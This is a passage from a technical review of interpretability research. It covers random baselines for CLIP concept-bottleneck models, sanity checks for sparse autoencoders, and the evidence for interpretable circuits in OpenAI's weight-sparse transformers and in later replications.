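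Random words can also work as well as meaningful ones without any further training. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "A photo of a waffle". An earlier method had GPT-3 add descriptions to these phrases, such as "which has a round shape", and averaged the similarities for each class. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced the descriptions with random words or characters, such as "jmhj, !J#m".

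Across eight datasets, average accuracy was 57.34% with class names alone, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with the random strings. With two other versions of CLIP, the descriptions beat the random strings by 0.2 and 0.6 points. Most of the small gain therefore seems to come from averaging over several phrasings. When Roth and colleagues used only the best-matching description instead of the average, accuracy fell, although a relevant description should have helped most there.

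CLIP still uses the meaning of the text in these tests, because every phrase contains the class name. Adding a broad category, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle", raised the average accuracy for plain class names from 57.34% to 58.96%. Most of that gain came from satellite photographs, where accuracy rose from 41% to 49%. Stating that the classes are types of land use resolves ambiguities that a list of fine details does not.

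### Why a long list needs no meaning

Suppose a network represents an image by two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and a concept layer turns them into two scores with arbitrary weights:

a = z₁ + 2z₂

b = 3z₁ − z₂

Neither score, a or b, means anything, but the final layer can recover the original numbers from them, because z₁ = (a + 2b)/7 and z₂ = (3a − b)/7. A linear classifier can therefore do as well on the scores as on the original numbers.

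Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version. Let d be the number of entries in the network's vector z, and k the number of concepts, each a random weighted sum of those entries. For a linear classifier on z with weights w, the best imitation built on the random concepts has an expected squared error of at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

Here λ measures how much z varies in its most variable direction. The limit shrinks steadily as the list of concepts grows, and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as entries in z. This is also why random digit concepts predicted so well whether a number was odd or even in the experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues.

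Yan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their random words. CLIP's vectors for random strings are nearly perpendicular, so a list with as many strings as the image vector has dimensions preserves nearly all of the image vector's information. The vectors for phrases about coloured wings point in similar directions, which would explain why a long list of them loses information.

The proof assumes that the concept layer passes on unrounded scores and that the final layer can use all of them. Restricting the final layer should therefore make random concepts less useful.

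### Five concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of concepts per class that have a nonzero weight in the final layer. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, few enough concepts for a person to inspect. Their model, VLG-CBM, takes concepts from a language model and trains its concept layer on labels from an object detector. The table compares its accuracy with that of an untrained, random concept layer, both at an NEC of 5.

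| Images | Network that processes them | Random layer | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | CLIP | 67.55% | 88.55% |
| 1,000 everyday classes (ImageNet) | CLIP | 18.04% | 59.74% |
| 1,000 everyday classes (ImageNet) | ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 73.15% |
| Birds (CUB) | CLIP | 25.37% | 60.38% |
| Birds (CUB) | ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 75.79% |

The limit creates a gap of at least 21 points in four of the five rows, but only 7 points in the last. In that row, the random layer also beats LF-CBM, an earlier concept model, by 15 points, probably because the ResNet-18 had already learned to tell these birds apart, so even a few random mixtures of its activations are enough to identify many species.

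The limit also makes short explanations more faithful to the model's decisions. Many interfaces show only the five concepts that contributed most to a decision. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class, 49%, 81% and 98% of decisions changed in three earlier models without a limit. In VLG-CBM, which was trained under the limit, 0.12% changed.

### Concept labels that contain the class

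The random layer was not a matched baseline because it received no concept training, whereas VLG-CBM's layer was trained on labels that could have contained information about the class. Testing whether those labels contributed to the result requires running VLG-CBM's own training procedure with random words.

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared VLG-CBM's concepts with random words on a bird dataset. With only one or two concepts per prediction, VLG-CBM came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network, even when the concepts were random words.

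This happens because of how the photographs are labelled. The language model proposes concepts for each species, and the detector looks for those concepts only in photographs of that species. If "red crown" is proposed for only one woodpecker species, a red crown on any other bird is labelled absent. A unit trained on these labels learns to recognise that woodpecker, so it would work equally well if the concept had any other name.

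De Santis and colleagues then had the detector look for every concept in every photograph. Accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random words, and the real words scored slightly higher when few concepts were allowed. Most of the apparent benefit of VLG-CBM's concepts on birds therefore came from how it assigned labels. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), VLG-CBM largely avoided leakage on one dataset but showed 92% leakage on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs.

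NEC has a further drawback when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model, although a single class may need many different concepts to cover all its images. De Santis and colleagues instead measure the number of contributing concepts (NCC) for each decision. A concept's contribution is the size of its score multiplied by its weight. The NCC is the number of concepts, counted from the largest contribution down, needed to reach at least 95% of the total. If five concepts contribute 50, 30, 16, 3 and 1, the first three reach 96%, so the NCC is 3.

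De Santis and colleagues' model, M-CBM, was 73.70% accurate on birds at an average NCC of 5, compared with 69.12% for VLG-CBM with the corrected labels and 76.67% for the ordinary network. M-CBM beat its random-word version at an NCC of 3 to 5, but not by much at 10 or more. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that random words still do far better than chance when NCC is limited. A paper that reports accuracy with five concepts should therefore also report accuracy with five random ones, trained in the same way.

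### Readable features in untrained transformers

The random-word tests replace the names of concepts. A sparse autoencoder finds features in a model's activations before anyone names them, so a researcher can instead replace the trained model with an untrained one. If the autoencoder finds learned features, it should find fewer of them in the untrained model.

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models and several random versions, including the models before training. In other versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers but kept the mean and variance of each weight matrix. As a control, they also ran the trained models with a new random vector each time a word appeared.

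Each feature was scored in two steps. A language model described the feature from the text that activated it, and then a language model used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activated the feature. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random models was clearer in the smallest models. This is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

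A transformer with random weights can produce readable features because it still receives real language. Each word has its own vector, and most words are absent from most sentences. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z is nonzero only for the few active features. A random layer W turns it into Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few features are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. Experiments on artificial data suggest that random networks may even make their inputs sparser, though Heap and colleagues don't settle whether this matters more than the sparsity already in the input.

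The features of random models mostly respond to one word, such as "trainers" or "papers". Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four has 2 bits. The average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in random models it stayed lower and did not rise in the same way.

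The control's features also had high entropy, but nobody could describe them, so high entropy alone doesn't indicate an abstract feature. Only the trained models produced features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Counting such features would be a better measure than the average score, because easily described single-word features dominate that average.

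A high score for an autoencoder feature cannot establish that the model learned it. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network performs a simple computation, such as preserving the identity of each word, and that an autoencoder might describe this computation correctly. They do not conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models, and they cite work on chess in which autoencoders found considerably more structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

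### Random dictionaries on a trained model

The opposite test keeps the trained language model and makes the autoencoder partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They stored 3,200 features in vectors of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct feature count and sparsity.

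Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance in the data but found almost none of the 3,200 features (one found 3). The fourth, TopK, found nearly all of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common.

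Korznikov and colleagues took real activations from Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. They compared a fully trained autoencoder with three restricted ones. An autoencoder's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder stores the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. The table gives results for one design with about 160 active features.

| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy of a one-feature probe | Editing score |
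|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept close to random directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probe predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, using the single feature that best separates the examples. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing some features can make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

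Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match trained autoencoders on the standard measures. The probe result supports them, since even random directions come within 3 points of the trained version. This happens because some of the 73,728 features will fit a concept by chance. Anyone who reports the best feature for a concept should therefore report the best random one too.

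The rest of the evidence supports only a weaker conclusion. The headline comparison uses the best restricted version for each measure, but no single restricted version matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. In tests across three models and layers, with three training runs each, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs, a difference that is not significant may still be real.

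The editing score also has a high floor because it averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving others alone. An edit that does nothing should therefore score about 0.5. One restricted autoencoder on Llama 3 explained no variance and performed at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained one. These near-equal scores mainly reflect the inability of either autoencoder to edit the model well. On Gemma, fixing the decoder at random removed most of the trained autoencoder's advantage over the floor of about 0.5.

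The version in the second row matched the trained one on editing, but calling it random is misleading. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, which still let it reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a true feature (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction, but that leaves plenty of room for partial learning. When they raised the minimum to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3 with a true feature, the editing score fell only to 0.681.

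The interpretability scores raise a similar problem. The version in the second row scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90, where guessing would score 0.5. But this score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the second-row version's encoder was trained. A baseline with a random encoder, the part this score tests, did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

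Korznikov and colleagues say their results criticize evaluation methods and are not a verdict against autoencoders. For new designs, they advise training all three restricted versions on the same data, repeating the runs, and judging the gap separately for each measure.

### Simple methods and the case for discovery

Even if an autoencoder has learned real features, a user may not need it. To detect whether a text is about medicine, for example, a researcher can train an ordinary probe directly on the model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that probes built on autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering a model's behaviour.

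In both tasks, the researcher starts with a concept already in mind. A probe needs labelled examples of that concept, while an autoencoder can help researchers find concepts that nobody thought to label. This is the strongest argument for autoencoders, and a probe's higher accuracy on known concepts does not weaken it.

M-CBM uses an autoencoder in this way. De Santis and colleagues train one on an ordinary image classifier. GPT-4.1 then proposes a name for each feature from ten images that activate it and ten that do not. Because the name may be wrong, GPT-4.1 also labels up to about 1,000 images for the presence of each named concept, and a new concept layer learns from these labels. A misleading feature can still produce a useless concept, but it cannot pass hidden information directly to the prediction because the final classifier does not use the autoencoder's activations.

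On birds, this concept layer predicted its own concepts with an average AUC of 90%, against 62% for VLG-CBM with corrected labels. This suggests that concepts taken from the classifier are easier to learn than those a language model proposes in advance. But the labels also came from different automated annotators, GPT-4.1 for this layer and an object detector for VLG-CBM, and GPT-4.1 may label images more consistently.

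To test whether a learned dictionary helps discover concepts, researchers could put the features of a random dictionary through the same naming and labelling process. If the resulting classifiers were as accurate and their concepts as learnable, the results would be due to GPT-4.1 and the images rather than the learned dictionary. The test could also count the proposed concepts that experts had not thought of but later confirmed.

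### When the baseline is unfair

A baseline can score lower because a rule of the comparison favors the other method. At an NEC of 5, Srivastava and colleagues report that the method of Yan and colleagues classified 3.63% of the birds correctly, compared with 25.37% for the random layer. In Yan and colleagues' method every class uses every concept, so the limit leaves five concepts for all 200 species. With the random layer, each species could use a different five out of 512. The result shows that sharing so short a list lowers accuracy, but it does not show that the chosen concepts carry less information than random ones.

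The result is different when the lists are equally long. With 32 concepts and a different version of CLIP, Yan and colleagues reached 60.27% accuracy on the birds, compared with 40.58% for 32 concepts drawn at random from GPT-3's list. This comparison isolates the benefit of choosing concepts well, but it doesn't test whether concepts need to be meaningful, because all of them are.

Untrained networks can also differ from trained ones in ways that have nothing to do with learning. Training changes the typical size of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. When Heap and colleagues randomised the weights but preserved their typical size, the resulting networks resembled the trained models more closely than newly initialised networks did. A gap between a trained network and a newly initialised one may therefore partly reflect the size of the weights. One of the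 randomised versions also kept the trained word vectors, so it still contained some of what the model had learned.

Skirzyński and colleagues define the gain from a concept model as its accuracy after people correct its concepts, minus the accuracy of an ordinary model without help. This is the right comparison for a clinic choosing between those two arrangements, but it does not show that the concept layer caused the gain, because the corrections add information that the ordinary model never receives. A stricter comparison would have the same people spend the same time checking the ordinary model's predictions.

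Sometimes no single baseline can match a redesigned model in every way that matters. A weaker model may be easier to interpret only because it has learned less, so an ordinary model of equal accuracy is a useful comparison. But a redesigned model may need many more neurons to reach that accuracy, so the Sparse Transformer study added a second baseline as wide as the redesigned model. When a redesign changes several parts, each part needs its own baseline, such as the SoLU study's model with only the extra layer norm.

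## The tests applied to weight-sparse transformers

In 2025, Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI reported language models in which the part responsible for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models. Their paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, is a good case for applying all the tests because it describes its weaknesses in detail and other researchers examined the claim in 2026.

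### Training with few connections

Ordinary transformers are dense: nearly all their weights are nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to nearly every entry of the residual stream, the vector that carries information between layers. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues wanted each neuron to have only a few connections, which should discourage a model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

The researchers trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. The share of nonzero weights fell during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network.

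These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. This is partly because computations with scattered nonzero weights can't run efficiently on the chip units built for dense matrix multiplication. On an H100, those units do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the other units do about 60 trillion.

### One circuit, step by step

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of nodes that can do the task without the rest of the model. A node is a neuron, an entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, or an entry of an attention head's internal vectors. An edge is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes.

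A pruning procedure learns an on-off switch for every node. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data, a method called mean ablation. The procedure minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. A circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges does this almost perfectly:

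1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head multiplies a number from the final token, its query, by a number from each earlier token, its key, to set the attention weights. The first neuron supplies the key, so the head attends to the opening mark.
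3. The second neuron supplies the value that the head copies to the final token. Its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that someone could find such a circuit by following the edges, without having a task in mind.

### What exactly is the gain?

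Gao, Rajaram and colleagues counted the edges in the smallest circuit that reached a given task loss, then averaged the counts over the tasks. They compared the sparse model with a dense model of comparable pretraining loss, meaning the two predict ordinary code about equally well. They ran the same pruning procedure on both and tuned its settings separately for every model and task. The 16-fold difference held at every loss they tried.

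However, counting edges favours a sparse model. Suppose a circuit has 12 nodes in each of two adjacent layers. In a dense model, 144 edges join them. If only 1 weight in 16 is nonzero, about 9 do. The sparse circuit is then 16 times smaller by edge count, even though a reader has just as many nodes to understand.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image transformers. The circuits behind individual image classes had about 3 times fewer weights after 70% pruning and 9 times fewer after 90%, but they had slightly more nodes, at 15.6 to 15.9% of the total compared with 15.0% in the dense model. Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights may have a different effect, because it can organise the computation around the few connections available, while pruning cuts connections from a computation that is already organised.

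A replication that counts nodes, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), supports that suggestion. Drori trained small two-layer models on simple stories. On two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The models had different numbers of nonzero weights, so this comparison is less controlled than OpenAI's. It shows that the gain is not just due to counting edges, but it gives no node-based figure to compare with the 16.

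### Could the complexity have moved?

The complexity removed from the weights could have moved into the activations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found evidence against this: sparser weights also made the activations in the residual stream more concentrated. But an activation can also carry information in its size. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, one node has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. An explanation of this node has to cover what the levels mean as well as when the node is active.

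To test how much the sizes of activations matter, the researchers replaced each node's activation with one of two fixed values and measured the task loss. The results were noisy, but at a fixed model size, this generally harmed circuits less when the model had more nonzero weights. Models with fewer nonzero weights tended to have smaller circuits. The sparsest models may therefore need fewer edges partly because the sizes of their activations carry more information, which an edge count ignores.

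Extra width is a less likely explanation for the small circuits. A sparse model is much wider than a dense model with the same loss, so the pruning procedure has more nodes to choose from. But when the researchers kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the loss rose and circuits still shrank, which width alone can't explain. Explaining the whole model would still mean naming many more nodes, and circuits for 20 tasks cover only a small part of that work.

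The models also have one dense part, a table that adds a score for every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries. The table deliberately moves complexity to a place where it is easy to read, since each entry only represents how likely one token is to follow another.

A more serious concern is that pruning can remove nodes that contribute to the right answer. Switching off nodes shortens the network's vectors, and the next normalisation step lengthens them again. If a hundred nodes each contribute slightly to the right answer, a circuit with only five of them can still work because normalisation amplifies their small contribution. When Drori prevented this by fixing the rescaling at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger.

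A similar restriction changed the comparison between Zhang's dense and pruned image models. Without the restriction, circuits reproduced the dense models and the models with 70% of weights removed much less well, while circuits for the models with 90% removed did almost as well as before. This made the heavily pruned models look simpler than they were. It is an open question whether OpenAI's 16-fold gap would shrink, grow or stay the same under this restriction.

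### Does the model use the circuit?

A circuit that can do a task on its own might not be the one the full model uses. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues therefore ran the reverse test, switching off only the circuit. Performance on the tasks collapsed, so the model does depend on those nodes.

Drori showed that necessary nodes can behave differently in a pruned circuit than in the full model. One node was active on female names in the pruned circuit but on male names in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head spread its weight evenly over the sentence, although it attended strongly to the name in the full model. Averaging over all the words still picked out the name because the circuit kept only value nodes that respond to names.

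The clearest failure was on new inputs. In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. Drori pruned a model using only prompts in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those circuits had learned the second rule. These circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender. The full model gave it 81%, so it can't have been using that rule.

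These results don't transfer directly to OpenAI's circuits. Drori set discarded nodes to zero instead of their averages because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later judged that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name. Drori also stresses that the pruning is at fault, not weight-sparse training.

The OpenAI paper acknowledges the same weakness. In a stricter test, each discarded node takes values it had on other, randomly chosen inputs, and early results suggested that this test is much harder for circuits to pass. A comment under Drori's post proposes a further test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which discarded nodes to switch off. A circuit that works only because the effects of the missing nodes happen to cancel out would fail this test. Drori suggests finding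 a pruning method that gives faithful circuits and then comparing sparse and dense models again. Until someone does, the 16-fold figure measures how small a working circuit can be, which may differ from the size of the circuit the model uses.

### Does a person understand the result?

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, so they also studied three circuits by hand. They chose these circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each, including the time spent removing nodes that the pruning had missed.

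Their best evidence of understanding comes from the bracket circuit. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and predicts a double closing bracket if the average is high enough. If this explanation is right, two tricks should fool the model. A very long list should dilute the average, so that the model closes a nested list with too few brackets. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average, so that the model adds one closing bracket too many. Both tricks worked, which they probably would not have done if the explanation were merely plausible. The first also worked on the unpruned model and on dense models of similar ability.

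Other circuits were harder to understand. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the description leaves out 59 nodes with another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task. They also acknowledge that in more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

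Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights without reference to a particular task. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program to describe those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To pass, the weight had to recover at least 75% of its effect when active only where the program applied, and at most 25% when active only elsewhere. The program could apply to at most half of the text.

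| Model | Weights that passed on one new sample of text | Weights that passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. They varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the programs, but the order of the four models did not change. The gap also widened under the stricter check, whereas many of the gains in earlier sections shrank.

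The test suits sparse models, because a single weight in a dense model rarely has enough effect to describe. Sparse training is partly meant to change that, but a dense model's low score doesn't show that its computation is unreadable in some other unit, such as a group of weights. Even a weight that passes is only partly explained, because the program describes when the weight matters but not what it does in those cases. In the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights did not pass reliably.

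Neither team asked outsiders to read circuits from both sparse and dense models. In a direct test, people would receive a sparse or a dense circuit for the same task, without being told which, and predict the full model's answers on new inputs.

### Were the comparisons fair?

OpenAI rightly compared the sparse and dense models at equal performance, but the dense models may contain smaller circuits than it found. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a dense model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. That figure can't be compared with OpenAI's edge counts, because it covers only neurons and a different task, but it suggests that better search methods can find fairly small circuits in dense models too.

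Researchers have also extracted circuits from a model with sparse activations. Korznikov and colleagues studied the Sparse Transformer, in which most neurons are off at any moment. After a first example, they extracted circuits for 15 more prompts. In 14 cases, 50 neurons or fewer kept at least 95% of the probability of the model's prediction, with a median of 12 neurons. Each of these circuits explains a single prompt, while OpenAI's circuits have to work across a whole task.

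As a control, Drori invented an arbitrary task that no model would have learned. The correct next word was "is" after a sentence opening with a male name and "when" after one opening with a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of these right, while the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore build a small circuit for something the model never does, and only the difference between 10 and 30 nodes is evidence that the model had learned the real task.

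Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did not prune untrained models for comparison. Drori mentions earlier work in which similar methods found working subnetworks in image models with random weights, so the comparison is worth running. It would need an untrained model with the same width and share of nonzero weights. If that model's circuits were nearly as small, much of the gain would come from the pruning and the sparse wiring, but this question is still open.

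### Does the gain hold as models grow?

Across the range they tested, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowered its loss and shrank its circuits. A wider model has more ways to place the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them. They kept the number of layers constant, so the result gives little evidence about deeper models, where SoLU's gain became uncertain.

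Researchers could not keep weight-sparse transformers interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in late 2026. More training improved the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

One independent test comes close to that limit. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, trained a weight-sparse model the size of GPT-2 Small with 26.8 million nonzero weights. They compared it with an alternative that needs less compute, in which they rewrote each weight matrix of the existing dense GPT-2 as a product of two sparse matrices and then adjusted the nonzero values.

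| | Trained sparse | Rewritten from GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 26.8 million | 26.8 million |
| Text used | 2,884 million tokens | 20.6 million tokens |
| Loss | 3.45 | 3.44 |

On two tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally small. On the other two, switching off the sparse-trained model's circuits did little or no harm, so those circuits did not capture what the model relied on. The rewritten model passed this test on all four tasks.

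This result is a reason for caution about larger models, but the test differed from OpenAI's in important ways. Yan and colleagues did not limit the activations, and they ranked nodes by a gradient-based score, although OpenAI had found that learned switches give far smaller circuits than such scores. The token counts also leave out GPT-2's original training text. Even so, the rewriting method is now the baseline that other methods for studying existing models need to outperform.

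### Why the researchers expect it to last

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues do not expect anyone to train frontier models with sparse weights, because scattered nonzero weights will always run inefficiently on hardware built for dense ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that the team accepts the downside of having to train a new model because the circuits come out so clean. The appeal is that when most weights are zero, a reader knows that most nodes do not interact directly.

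They are optimistic partly because of the results with width. Sparse autoencoders often have millions of features, while these models are only thousands of entries wide, so widening the models further might separate the concepts that still share nodes. They also think training could be made faster and sparse weights could be combined with experts. With such improvements, they hope to build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3. But they acknowledge that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

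The readable models would be most useful if dense models worked in a similar way, and there is some evidence that they do. The same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different seeds. The researchers also trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's node for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second trial, on predicting a colon.

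Direct comparisons of circuits are less encouraging. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), which makes a trained model's attention sparse instead of its weights, reports that only 40 to 50% of the most important heads were the same before and after. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and weight-sparse models to predict steps in simple logical proofs. When they compared groups of connections, a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than chance. The ten highest-scoring attention heads seemed to match much better, but most of that agreement disappeared when the researchers broke ties in the scores at random.
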